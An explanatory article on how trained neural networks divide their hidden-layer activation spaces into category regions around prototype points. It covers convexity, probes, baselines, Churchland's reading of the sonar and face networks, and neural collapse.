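# Prototype points and category regions in the hidden layers of neural networks

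## What is an activation space, and how is it divided into category regions?

An artificial neural network is a computing system built from many simple units joined by weighted connections. When the network receives an input, such as a photograph or a recorded sound, each unit takes on a number, called its activation value. The activation values of the units in one layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit, called the layer's activation space. Every input therefore corresponds to a point in this space. Since the late 1980s, philosophers and modellers have studied trained networks by looking at where the inputs of one category fall in the space, which point sits in the middle of them, and what separates one category from the next.

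*The Philosophy of Neuroscience* (Bickle, Mandik and Landreth, 2019) gives a picture of the idea, adapted from the philosopher Paul Churchland's 1989 work. In it, an irregular surface divides a three-dimensional space in two. Each side corresponds to a concept, and the concept's prototype is the centre point of that side or a small volume around it.

An analyst could place the surface between two category regions by measuring distances between recorded points, or its position could follow from how the rest of the network turns each point into an output. These two surfaces may differ, so a claim about a network's categories may be true of one but not the other.

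### Units, layers and activation vectors

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* defines the influence of one unit on another as the first unit's activation value multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The receiving unit adds up these influences and passes the sum through an activation function. A step function with a threshold of 0.65 turns a sum of 0.7 into an activation of 1 and a sum of 0.2 into 0. A sigmoid function has an S-shaped curve and yields graded values between 0 and 1. Many current networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

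Input units hold the data, output units hold the result, and the units in between are hidden units. The connection weights start out random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes backpropagation as the most widely used supervised training method. It compares the network's output for each training example with the desired output and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the difference. Nobody decides in advance what each hidden unit should represent, and training tends to spread a category over many units, which is a good reason to study whole layers. For example, one early network that learned to pronounce English text developed a characteristic pattern across all its hidden units for consonants and another for vowels, with no single unit reserved for either.

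An activation vector is the list of activation values that one input produces across the units of a layer, written (h1, h2, ..., hn) for a layer of n units. If a layer has two units, its activation vectors are points in a plane. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) examines an image model in which each layer's activation space has 768 dimensions. In any number of dimensions, the Euclidean distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

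A transformer, the design behind current language models and many image models, computes a separate activation vector for each patch of an image or piece of a text. To get one point per image, Tětková and colleagues averaged the vectors across all patches. Using the vector from a single patch instead would give a different set of points for the same network and images.

The readout is the part of the network after the layer under study. If that layer is the last hidden one, the readout is usually a single set of weights; if it comes earlier, the readout includes the later hidden layers. The readout assigns an output to every point in the space, including points that no input has produced. A decision region is the set of all points that the readout assigns to the same category. A cluster is a group of recorded points that lie closer to one another than to the rest, regardless of how the readout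 categorizes them.

In neuroscience, *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* treats the neural representation of a concept such as dog as a "concept manifold", the set of points that its examples produce. This set may be compact or scattered, and the points between its members remain unassigned to any category. "Category region" is the general term for any part of activation space that someone assigns to a category, on any of these grounds.

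### Making a reading

The analyst first runs labelled inputs through the trained network and records each input's activation vector at the chosen layer. The analyst then averages the vectors in each category to get that category's prototype point, so the prototype for "dog" is the mean of all the dog vectors. Assigning every point in the space to the category with the nearest prototype partitions the space into regions that do not overlap. Finally, the analyst checks this partition against the readout by counting how often the nearest prototype belongs to the category that the network outputs.

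Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, turned this check into a formula. The mismatch at a layer is

mismatch = (inputs whose nearest category mean differs from the network's output) / (all inputs).

They computed the means from training examples only, but measured the mismatch on both training and test examples. In image classifiers for handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs, the mismatch was lower in deeper layers. They report the same tendency in BERT, a language model, after further training to classify sentences. The image classifiers were trained for 350 passes over their data, well past the point where they fitted nearly every training example. Training for this long pulls activation vectors towards their category means, so networks trained differently may not have such a low mismatch.

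Tětková and colleagues distinguish data labels, which people have given to the inputs, from model labels, which are the network's outputs. If a network misclassifies a photograph of a wolf as a husky, the photograph counts towards the wolf mean under data labels and towards the husky mean under model labels. Data labels are useful for studying where photographs of wolves end up in the space, while model labels are better for studying how the network sorts its inputs.

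Some networks have no category outputs because they were trained on a task such as filling in hidden parts of an image. To obtain model labels for these, Tětková and colleagues froze the network and trained one linear layer on top of it. A small classifier like this, trained on recorded activation vectors, is called a probe. On an image model with 1,000 categories, the probe classified 46.8 per cent of validation images correctly, compared with 83.6 per cent for a version whose whole network was trained further on the categories. The decision regions of such a network depend partly on the probe, since the original network had no output for "dog".

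### An example with two hidden units

The activation space of a network with two hidden units can be drawn on paper. Suppose the network sorts sonar echoes into mines and rocks, as a network did in the 1980s, and its hidden units have activation values x and y, each between 0 and 1. Three mine echoes give the points (0.9, 0.2), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.4), and three rock echoes give (0.1, 0.8), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.7). Each category's prototype is the average of its points, which is (0.8, 0.3) for mines and (0.2, 0.7) for rocks.

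A point (x, y) is equally far from both prototypes when

(x - 0.8)² + (y - 0.3)² = (x - 0.2)² + (y - 0.7)².

The squares of x and y appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves 1.2x - 0.8y = 0.2, or 6x - 4y = 1. This is a straight line that crosses the segment between the two prototypes at a right angle at its midpoint. Points with 6x - 4y above 1 are nearer to the mine prototype.

Now suppose the readout gives "mine" whenever x - y exceeds 0.1, and "rock" otherwise. Both rules classify all six recorded echoes correctly, so the mismatch is zero. A seventh echo lands at (0.55, 0.5). Here 6x - 4y is 1.3, and the point lies 0.32 from the mine prototype and 0.40 from the rock prototype, so the nearest-mean rule classifies it as a mine. But x - y is only 0.05, so the network outputs "rock".

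The two boundary lines cross at (0.3, 0.2), and the two rules disagree on about 11 per cent of the square of activation values, even though they classify all six echoes the same way. An analyst's partition can therefore differ from the network's even when the two agree on every recorded case. Moving an activation vector across x - y = 0.1 would switch the network's output, but moving it across only the nearest-mean line, 6x - 4y = 1, would not, because that line just summarises where the six echoes fell.

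### Why some regions are convex

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent and a pair of separate discs are not.

Nearest-mean regions, which mathematicians call Voronoi cells, are always convex. A flat boundary separates any two means, and each side of it is a half-space. A category's cell is the set of points on that category's side of its boundary with every other category, so the cell is an intersection of half-spaces. If two points lie in all of these half-spaces, so does the line segment between them, which makes the cell convex.

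A linear readout produces convex regions too. It computes a score for each category, a weighted sum of the activation values plus a constant, and picks the category with the highest score. Softmax, the usual last step of a classifier, turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, and *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes softmax as a smooth version of choosing the largest. Suppose "mine" has the highest score at point a and also at point b. At a point a fraction t of the way from a to b, every category's score is (1 - t) times its score at a plus t times its score at b. Since "mine" has the highest score at both a and b, it also has the highest score at every point between them. The supplement to the journal version of Tětková and colleagues'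 paper, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), gives formal proofs for softmax regions and for Voronoi cells.

*Decision Potential Surface* (2025) describes softmax regions as convex polytopes, bodies with flat faces, that together form a "Voronoi-like partition". But they need not be the Voronoi cells of the category means. The squared distance from a point p to a mean m is |p|² - 2m·p + |m|², where m·p is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term |p|² is the same for every category, so choosing the nearest mean is the same as choosing the largest value of m·p - |m|²/2. Nearest-mean sorting is therefore a linear readout whose weights are the means. In the sonar example, its scores would be 0.8x + 0.3y - 0.365 for "mine" and 0.2x + 0.7y - 0.265 for "rock". Training can produce quite different weights, as the example's readout illustrates.

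Convexity also matters in theories of concepts, where Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, link it to prototypes. They argue that because a convex region has more and less central positions, some members should count as better examples than others, and that anyone who starts from prototypes should expect convex regions. With a linear or softmax readout, last-layer decision regions are convex for any weights, including random ones, so their convexity doesn't support this view.

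The category regions in an earlier layer may not be convex, because its readout contains further hidden layers. The logical function exclusive-or, or XOR, is a standard example. Its output is "yes" when exactly one of two units is on and "no" otherwise, so the "yes" points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the "no" points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). If both regions were convex, that point would belong to both, which is impossible. A linear readout therefore cannot compute XOR, although a network with a hidden layer in between can, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The mean of each category is also (0.5, 0.5), so assigning points to the nearest mean cannot distinguish the two categories, even though the network could separate them perfectly.

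Tětková and colleagues note that later layers of a deep network combine many convex pieces into each decision region, and that a union of convex pieces may have dents or consist of separate parts. Finding out how far the regions of real networks depart from convexity requires measurement. A nearest-mean partition cannot be used for this, because its regions are convex at every layer by construction.

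### What the choice of layer, distance and method changes

The same inputs form a different arrangement at each layer. One of the networks that Tětková and colleagues studied classifies recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors into four levels of physical activity. In plots of its first layer, each decision region appeared as several scattered patches, and by the last layer the regions looked more grouped. The plots were made with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional points in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours together. By the proof above, the four regions in the last layer are convex and separated by flat boundaries, but in the t-SNE plot other structure in the data dominated the grouping. Such a plot can therefore suggest what to measure, but it cannot establish the shape of a region.

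The measure of distance is also a choice. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors from the origin and ignores their lengths. Covariance-scaled (Mahalanobis) distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the points vary more. Suppose a larger sample of echoes showed that, within each category, the first unit's values spread three times as widely as the second unit's, with no correlation between the two. With the prototypes unchanged, the results for three points in the sonar network are then as follows.

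| Point | Euclidean | Cosine | Covariance-scaled | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.5) | mine | mine | mine | rock |
| (0.1, 0.05) | rock | mine | mine | rock |
| (0.6, 0.55) | mine | mine | rock | rock |

The second row is an echo that barely activates either unit. It is closer to the rock prototype but points in nearly the same direction as the mine prototype. None of the three measures matches the readout on all three points. The covariance-scaled version has flat boundaries only if all categories share one estimate of the spread. If each category has its own estimate, the squared terms no longer cancel, so the boundaries curve and the regions may no longer be convex.

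Euclidean distance has another weakness, which Armenta (2026) treats in general form in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*. Certain changes to a network's weights alter its hidden activations without changing the function it computes. In the sonar network, for example, we can double the activation of the second unit and halve the weight the readout gives it. (In a ReLU network, doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation.) Every echo still gets the same output, but the prototypes are now at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.4), and the echo that was at (0.6, 0.55) is now at (0.6, 1.1). Its nearest prototype was mine and is now rock. Nothing in the network's behaviour favours one version over the other. Armenta concludes that hidden activations depend on the network together with a particular choice of weights, so an application built on distances between them also depends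 on that arbitrary choice.

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* proves that any invertible combination of stretching, rotating and shifting keeps convex regions convex. Covariance-scaled distance also stays the same if the analyst re-estimates the covariance afterward, because the stretch affects the differences and the spread equally and cancels out. Activations can still be useful in practice despite their arbitrariness. Armenta compared them with a matrix that does not depend on the choice of weights, in the task of detecting images altered to fool a classifier. The activations of the last hidden layer worked better with five of the six detectors.

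Even the middle of a region can be defined in more than one way. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) compares three candidates in an image classifier whose last hidden layer has only two dimensions: the mean of a category's correctly classified examples, the readout's weight vector for the category, and the point where the classification loss is lowest. The weight vector often fit poorly, and the lowest-loss point appeared to fit best. The sonar network suggests why these can differ. The point it classifies most confidently as a mine is the corner (1, 0), where x - y is greatest, while the average mine lies at (0.8, 0.3).

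Without labels, an analyst has to find groups with a clustering method, and there are many to choose from. The k-means method places a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest, moves each centre to the mean of its points and repeats. Ward's method starts from single points and merges groups step by step. The supplement to Tětková and colleagues' paper compares 24 set-ups of four methods on a single layer, with 5,000 images from 100 categories and the number of clusters set to 10, 50 or 100. One common quality score, Calinski-Harabasz, is higher when clusters are tight and far apart. Across the 24 results, its correlation with the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the real image categories, was only 0.07, so choosing the set-up with the highest score would have given almost no assurance that its clusters matched the categories. For another score, the silhouette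 coefficient, the correlation was 0.68.

### Baselines: shuffled labels and untrained networks

A measurement can look orderly for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. The easiest safeguard is to shuffle the labels among the inputs and repeat the whole procedure. Tětková and colleagues did this for a score that measures how well paths between neighbouring points stay within one category. Random labels gave about 25 per cent with four categories and 0.13 per cent with 1,000, roughly one divided by the number of categories. A score of 20 per cent would therefore be below chance with four categories but far above chance with 1,000.

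Shuffling also exposes an error that is easy to make in many dimensions. Each point pulls its own category's mean slightly towards itself. If a layer of 768 units contained only independent random noise of equal strength, and 100 inputs were split at random into two "categories" of 50, more than 99 per cent of the points would lie nearer to their own group's mean. On fresh inputs, the same two means would do no better than chance. Real activation values vary together, which weakens the effect, but the remedy is still to compute the means from one set of inputs and test them on another.

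Random labels have no connection with the inputs, so a probe trained on them should do no better than chance on new inputs. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports this result for three models that process pictures and text together. Probes trained to tell real pictures from random noise reached an accuracy of at least 0.99 at their best layer. With random labels on the real-picture vectors, average accuracy was about 0.48, and no layer of any model exceeded 0.53. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found near-chance accuracy with shuffled labels in five language models. This control can detect faults in the procedure, but any sound procedure would pass it, so it doesn't show where the real structure came from.

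It is harder to tell how much of a probe's success is due to the probe. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits Hewitt and Liang with the standard method, which is to train the probe on a control task with randomised labels and judge its accuracy on the real task by how far it exceeds its accuracy on the control. Its literature review also cautions that when a linear probe fails to find a property, this shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that point in the network.

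An untrained network, with the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, tends to keep similar inputs close together, so categories that already differ in the input still differ several layers later. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful single dimensions in trained and untrained versions of three language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the untrained versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and the trained ones between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarity among the input vectors that passes through the random weights.

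Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a smaller difference between trained and randomised networks. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express each activation vector as a combination of a few recurring components. A language model then writes a description of each component, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the component is active. In many settings the scores for randomised networks were similar to those for trained ones, more so in large models than in small ones. When the researchers instead fed a trained network fresh noise in place of each word's usual input vector, the scores fell close to chance. This suggests that much of the apparent structure comes from regularities in the text. However, components in the later layers of trained networks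 responded to a wider variety of words than those in randomised networks, which still responded to only one or a few.

A network can be made random in more than one way, and the choice affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues used the weights from before training, and also new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The network with new random weights behaved more like the trained network. In another version, they kept the trained input vectors for words and randomised the rest, which leaves some learning in the baseline.

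When interpreting category regions, the useful figure is the difference in probe accuracy between a trained network and the same network with random weights. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes this comparison for a language model. Probes reached 94 per cent accuracy on the trained model's activation vectors and 84 per cent on those from the version with random weights.

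## Where did the idea of reading networks this way come from?

The sonar example in the previous section simplifies a real network that R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1988. A year later, the philosopher Paul Churchland used their network to argue that a trained network's concepts are regions of its activation space. His drawing of those regions became the standard picture.

### The sonar network

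Gorman and Sejnowski trained networks to tell whether a sonar signal had bounced off a metal cylinder or off a rock of roughly the same shape. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the notes that accompany their data, lists 111 echoes from the cylinder (the "mines") and 97 from the rock, from angles spanning 90 degrees for the cylinder and 180 degrees for the rock. Each echo is a set of 60 numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the energy in one frequency band over a certain period.

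Each network had 60 input units and two output units, one for the cylinder and one for the rock. Gorman and Sejnowski tried networks with no hidden layer and with a single hidden layer of 2, 3, 6, 12 or 24 units. They trained each one by backpropagation for 300 passes over the training echoes. The network with 24 hidden units had 1,488 connections (60 × 24 + 24 × 2) but at most 192 training echoes.

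In the first of two series of experiments, they divided the 208 echoes at random into 13 sets of 16, trained on 12 sets and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this until every set had been the test set. Some splits gave poor results, presumably because the test set contained echoes from angles that were rare in the training set. For the second series, they therefore grouped the echoes by the Euclidean distance between their 60 numbers and divided each group between a training set and a test set of 104 echoes each. The table gives the average percentage of echoes that the networks classified correctly.

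| Hidden units | Random split, training | Random split, test | Balanced split, training | Balanced split, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 81.9 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 99.7 | 83.5 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

Even without a hidden layer, the network got about three quarters of the test echoes right, so the input already contained much of the difference between the two objects. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new echo the label of the most similar stored one, classified 82.7 per cent correctly. Three trained people, each tested on 100 echoes, scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have used information in the raw signal that is missing from the 60 numbers.

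In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, Gorman and Sejnowski identified features of the signal that the hidden units had learned to extract, and traced these features to patterns in the weights between the input and the hidden layer. Churchland was interested in the hidden layer as a whole.

We can't tell from these accuracy figures whether the cylinder echoes formed one cluster in the hidden layer. The same cylinder can sound quite different from its side and from its end, which is why the angles needed balancing, and a network could classify both kinds of echo correctly while keeping them far apart in that layer. The training procedure also ignored any error below 0.2. If the target outputs were 1 and 0, as is usual, an echo that produced 0.85 and 0.1 caused no further change to the weights. Training therefore did not directly pull such echoes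 closer to their mean.

### Churchland's reading of it

Churchland presented his account in the essay *On the nature of theories* (1989), which also appears in his book of the same year, *A Neurocomputational Perspective*. He was arguing against the view that knowledge consists mainly of sentences a person accepts, and that a scientific theory is a set of such sentences. In *Brainwork*, a long review of the book, McCauley (1993) explains that Churchland thought this view left out most skills and could not account for what infants and other animals know. Churchland wanted a form of representation that all of these could share.

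He already had part of an answer in how the brain codes colour. If each colour experience is a point in a space of neural activity, colours that look alike can be neighbouring points. The sonar network added a division into categories, which formed through training.

On Churchland's account, training divides the hidden layer's activation space into a region for mines and a region for rocks. Each contains a smaller region for the vectors of prototypical mines or rocks. More generally, he wrote that for any category F a trained network has learned, "all more-or-less typical Fs produce a characteristic profile of neuronal activity", while unusual or degraded Fs produce profiles at various distances from this prototype. To recognise something as an F is to have an activation vector close enough to the prototype.

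Churchland then extended the account from recognition to understanding. He argued that a person understands a puzzling event by taking it as an instance of a general type for which they already have a rich representation. One of his examples, as McCauley retells it, is a biologist who recognises some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA and so understands why they play no central role in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Another is Christiaan Huygens, the seventeenth-century physicist who proposed that light is a wave. On Churchland's account, thinking about light in a new context activated vectors in Huygens's brain that were close to the prototypes he already had for sound. McCauley objects that this describes the achievement but does not explain how Huygens came to supply the new context or how he noticed the analogy.

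The sonar network is far simpler than these examples. Churchland estimated that a typical prototype vector in the brain has at least 100 million elements, whereas the largest sonar network had 24 hidden units and two categories. The network does show that a system containing no sentences can learn to classify new cases, which was enough to make his alternative worth considering. The claim that scientific understanding works the same way is a conjecture.

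The drawing that Bickle and colleagues adapted from his work has three axes and an irregular surface between the two regions. Gorman and Sejnowski trained a network with three hidden units, which would have such a space, but its decision boundary must have been a flat plane, as with any linear readout, because both outputs pass through the same S-shaped function, which, like softmax, doesn't change which output is larger. An irregular surface could still fairly show where the recorded clusters lie, but it would be a surface drawn by the analyst, not the network's decision boundary.

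Churchland considered the partition an incomplete description of a network. Two networks with nearly identical partitions can have very different weights, and may respond differently to new inputs and learn differently from them. He wrote that one has to know the weights to explain how concepts change. Yet he also held that people behave alike because their activation spaces are similarly partitioned, even though their brains differ synapse by synapse. McCauley points out that these statements are in tension, since the partition looks dispensable in the first and central in the second. They are consistent if the partition predicts a network's current behavior and the weights determine how it will change, which is close to how Churchland himself put it.

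He also argued that a network with too many hidden units can deal with its training examples one by one and never find a general solution, so there are reasons beyond beauty to prefer simple theories. The sonar results provide little support for this. Going from 12 to 24 hidden units lowered test accuracy by 0.2 points with the random split and 1.2 points with the balanced one, and both changes are smaller than the variation between runs.

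### The face network

Churchland's other well-known example is a face-recognition network that Garrison Cottrell and his collaborators developed at the University of California, San Diego. In *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995), Churchland drew the activation space of an early version, with a region for faces divided into male and female regions. *EMPATH* (Cottrell and Metcalfe, 1990) describes a version that also had to recognise emotions.

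Their 160 photographs showed ten men and ten women, all psychology students, each pretending to feel eight different emotions. Cottrell and Metcalfe lined up the eyes and mouths, reduced each picture to 64 × 64 pixels and gave all the pictures the same average brightness and contrast. They then trained a network with 4,096 inputs, 40 hidden units and 4,096 outputs to reproduce each picture at its output. Because the hidden layer has far fewer units than the picture has pixels, the network can only reproduce the pictures by picking up regularities across the faces. The network received no names or other labels at this stage.

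Next, they used the 40 hidden activations as the input to separate classifiers. Classifiers with a single layer of weights identified the person in 99 per cent of the pictures, mistaking one woman for another in one picture, and got the sex right every time. The classifier for emotions had a further hidden layer of 20 units and performed less well. Because the identity and sex classifiers have only one layer of weights, their decision regions in the 40-unit layer must be convex, but those for emotions need not be.

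The perfect score for sex is weak evidence, because the classifier was tested on the same pictures it had trained on. In a space of 40 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 20 points into any two groups of ten, unless the points line up in some special way. If each student's eight pictures lay close together, the same readout could have learned to separate students with surnames early in the alphabet from those with surnames late in it. Success with the twenty familiar students therefore doesn't show that the layer has a male region and a female region. To show that, the boundary would have to work on people the network has never seen. The tests on new people that Cottrell and Metcalfe report, which used 40 pictures of five students, concern emotions, not sex. In those tests, the network did best on positive emotions and got worse with longer training.

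The weights into each hidden unit looked like random noise when displayed as a picture, and the units did not correspond to eyes, noses or the distances between them. Cottrell and Metcalfe then found the directions in the 40-dimensional space along which the activation vectors varied most, and turned these back into pictures, which resembled ghostly whole faces. They called such whole-object features "holons". This favours Churchland's choice to describe a layer by its vectors, since they would have learned very little from a list of what each unit responds to.

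Cottrell and Metcalfe also showed 40 of the pictures to ten people and asked whether each was a good example of each of the eight emotions. People judged "pleased" faces to be good examples of "delighted" 45 times out of 50. A partition does not easily capture this overlap, because it puts each face in only one region. The networks made some of the same confusions as people, but also some that people did not make, such as classifying delighted faces as angry. Part of this difference may have arisen because, for the comparison, Cottrell and Metcalfe lowered the networks' threshold until they produced a "yes" about as often as the people did.

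### The claims in the picture

Several claims are bundled together in Churchland's picture, and a network could satisfy some of them without the others.

The drawing shows each category as one compact region with no gaps. Churchland says only that typical members of a category share a characteristic profile, which puts them close together. The sonar network would not fit the drawing if its recorded cylinder echoes formed two separate groups, one for echoes from the side and one for echoes from the end.

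Churchland also claims that category regions nest inside one another, first about NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English text, and later about faces. The small prototype region inside the mine region is nested in a different way, because it contains the better examples of mines rather than a subcategory such as "large mine".

His definition of a prototype includes the claim that the centre is the typical case, which could make the claim circular. If a "typical" echo just means one whose vector is near the centre, no experiment could prove the claim wrong. Researchers can test it if they measure typicality independently, for example by asking people.

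**The border holds the ambiguous cases.** The drawing suggests this, but Churchland's definition only ranks examples by their distance from the prototype, and an example can be far from the prototype without being near a border. In the two-unit example of the previous section, the corner (1, 0), which the network classifies most confidently as a mine, is 0.36 away from the mine prototype. The point (0.55, 0.5) is nearer, at 0.32, yet the network classifies it as a rock. Unusual cases and ambiguous cases are therefore different, and experimenters have to specify which they are measuring.

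Churchland calls the partitions the closest thing in the brain to a conceptual framework, which commits him to the claim that a region represents its category. The sonar network shows why that claim needs an argument. Its "mine" region responds to echoes from a metal cylinder, but nothing in the region's shape or position makes it a region for mines rather than for metal cylinders, or for whatever acoustic feature sets these echoes apart.

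The claim that networks with the same geometry share concepts differs from Churchland's 1989 claim that people with similar partitions behave similarly. To conclude that such people share concepts, one must also assume that the partitions are the concepts, an assumption that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore later attacked. Having the same geometry is also a stronger condition than having the same partition, since two spaces can have the same dividing surfaces but different distances between the points inside them.

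### Prototypes in psychology

Churchland took the word "prototype" from psychology, where it was already used in the study of categories, most notably by Eleanor Rosch, who asked people how good an example of its category an item was. Psychologists have used the term to mean, among other things, a category's best example or a summary of its usual features. In each case, the evidence comes from how people judge and sort things. Churchland's prototype is a pattern of activation, so in principle a researcher could find it by recording from a network, without collecting people's judgments.

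McCauley thinks psychology can benefit from this. Prototype theories rely on similarity, which is hard to define because any two things are alike in some respect. In a trained network, similarity is measured by the distance between two activation vectors, and training determines which features of the input affect that distance. But Armenta showed that these distances are partly arbitrary, so they don't fully solve the problem of defining similarity.

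The match with psychology is also incomplete because an activation vector lists values without their attributes. Some psychological accounts describe a prototype as a list of both, such as "colour: red" and "shape: round" for an apple. McCauley refers to work by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou on the difficulty network models have in keeping attributes and values connected.

McCauley mainly criticizes how Churchland treats psychology as a science. Churchland had long argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a poor theory of the mind, which neuroscience would probably replace. But his central idea in 1989 came from cognitive psychology, as did the evidence that people's concepts have prototypes. Much of the case that network models resemble human minds also rested on psychological experiments. McCauley adds that the partitions Churchland described often match familiar distinctions,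 such as the one between vowels and consonants. He argues that when a lower-level theory recovers a higher-level category, we have more reason to keep that category.

Churchland accepted part of this. In an essay from the same period, which McCauley quotes, he allowed that neuroscience might smoothly absorb beliefs and desires rather than eliminate them. But he insisted that, either way, a more penetrating set of categories could displace those of everyday psychology. A network that learns to separate vowels from consonants doesn't rule this out, because it learns from examples people have already labelled using the familiar categories.

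McCauley argues that psychology supplies problems for neuroscience to solve and also describes phenomena independently, so researchers can use its descriptions to check their models. People's typicality judgements provide such a check for prototypes. A researcher can collect them without looking inside the network, then compare them with each item's distance from the prototype point.

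## Does each category form one compact region around one prototype?

In Churchland's drawing, each category occupies a single region without gaps, with the prototype in the middle. If a category's activation vectors instead formed two distant groups, their mean could fall in the empty space between them, and distance from that mean would be a poor measure of how typical an example is. The best evidence for the drawing comes from image classifiers that researchers kept training long after the networks stopped making mistakes on their training examples.

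### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three designs of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard collections of labelled images, ranging from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They focused on the terminal phase of training, which begins when the network first classifies every training example correctly. The weights keep changing during this phase because the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is still above zero. As they changed, the activation vectors in the last hidden layer moved towards a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse.

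To define neural collapse, let h be the activation vector of a training example, μ_c the mean of category c, and μ_G the average of all K category means. The centred mean m_c = μ_c - μ_G gives the category's position relative to that average. The readout gives category c the score w_c·h + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c a constant. Neural collapse has four properties:

- Variation within each category vanishes: h → μ_c for every training example of category c.
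- The centred means have equal lengths and equal angles: |m_c| = |m_d| and cos(m_c, m_d) = -1/(K - 1) for any two categories c and d.
- The readout weights align with the centred means: w_c = γm_c, with the same positive number γ for every category.
- Decisions reduce to the nearest mean: the category with the highest score w_c·h + b_c is the one with the smallest distance |h - μ_c|.

The value -1/(K - 1) follows from the centred means adding up to zero, which makes the dot product of any one of them with their sum zero too. If all have length L and every pair has the same cosine, then L² + (K - 1)L² × cosine = 0. Three categories are therefore 120 degrees apart, ten are about 96 degrees apart, and a thousand are almost exactly at right angles. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. No set of K directions has a lower average cosine, so no other arrangement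 could put every pair of categories at a wider angle.

With only two categories, the second property holds automatically. The prototypes of the two-unit sonar network were (0.8, 0.3) for mines and (0.2, 0.7) for rocks, which become (0.3, -0.2) and (-0.3, 0.2) after centring. They are equally long and point in opposite directions, as any two centred means must. The third property is not guaranteed. The network's readout compared x - y with 0.1, so its weights point along (1, -1), about 11 degrees away from the line between the prototypes. This is one reason its decisions differed from nearest-mean sorting.

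The fourth property depends on the centred means m_c having equal lengths. When h is also measured from μ_G, the nearest mean is the one with the largest value of m_c·h - |m_c|²/2. Equal lengths make the second term the same for every category, so only the direction of m_c affects the choice. A readout whose weights point along the centred means then chooses the category with the nearest mean, provided its constants account for the position of μ_G. Papyan and colleagues proved that the first two properties imply the last two.

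In a fully collapsed network, all of a category's training examples sit on its prototype point, so the point summarises them perfectly. The analyst's nearest-mean partition also coincides with the network's decision regions, which was not guaranteed in the sonar example.

### Why training favours this arrangement

Most classifiers learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for one example of category y is -log p_y, where p_y is the probability that softmax gives to the correct category. This is never exactly zero, since softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1. If the activation vector h could move freely, a small step to reduce the loss would take it in the direction

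Σ p_j (w_y - w_j), summed over all categories j other than y.

Each example's activation vector moves towards the weights of its own category and away from those of the others, most strongly away from the other category to which the network assigns the highest probability. Each example of category c also pulls that category's weights, w_c, towards its activation vector by an amount proportional to 1 - p_c, where p_c is the probability the network assigns to c for that example. Each example of another category pushes w_c away by an amount proportional to p_c. The weights and the activation vectors of a category therefore move towards each other until they point the same way.

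For given weights, the loss depends on the activation vector in the same way for every example of a category, so all of them share a best position. With any penalty on length this position is unique, and a network flexible enough to put every example there leaves no variation within the category. A similar argument explains the spacing between categories. If lengths are limited and the cosine between two categories is above -1/(K - 1), where K is the number of categories, the network separates those two less well, and moving them apart reduces the loss by more than it raises it elsewhere. Several mathematicians have used this reasoning to prove that the collapsed arrangement is optimal for equally common categories, usually by treating the activation vectors as free variables.

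The argument does not depend on what the inputs look like, so it also applies to a network large enough to memorise shuffled labels, whose "categories" would be arbitrary collections of pictures. Collapse on the training examples is therefore evidence that a network has learned its labels thoroughly, but not that the examples in a category have anything in common besides the label.

### How far standard training gets

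Neural collapse comes in degrees. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the characteristics of collapse appear even before the terminal phase of training and then develop gradually. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) claim that standard training rarely reaches the collapsed arrangement, even though it is the theoretical optimum.

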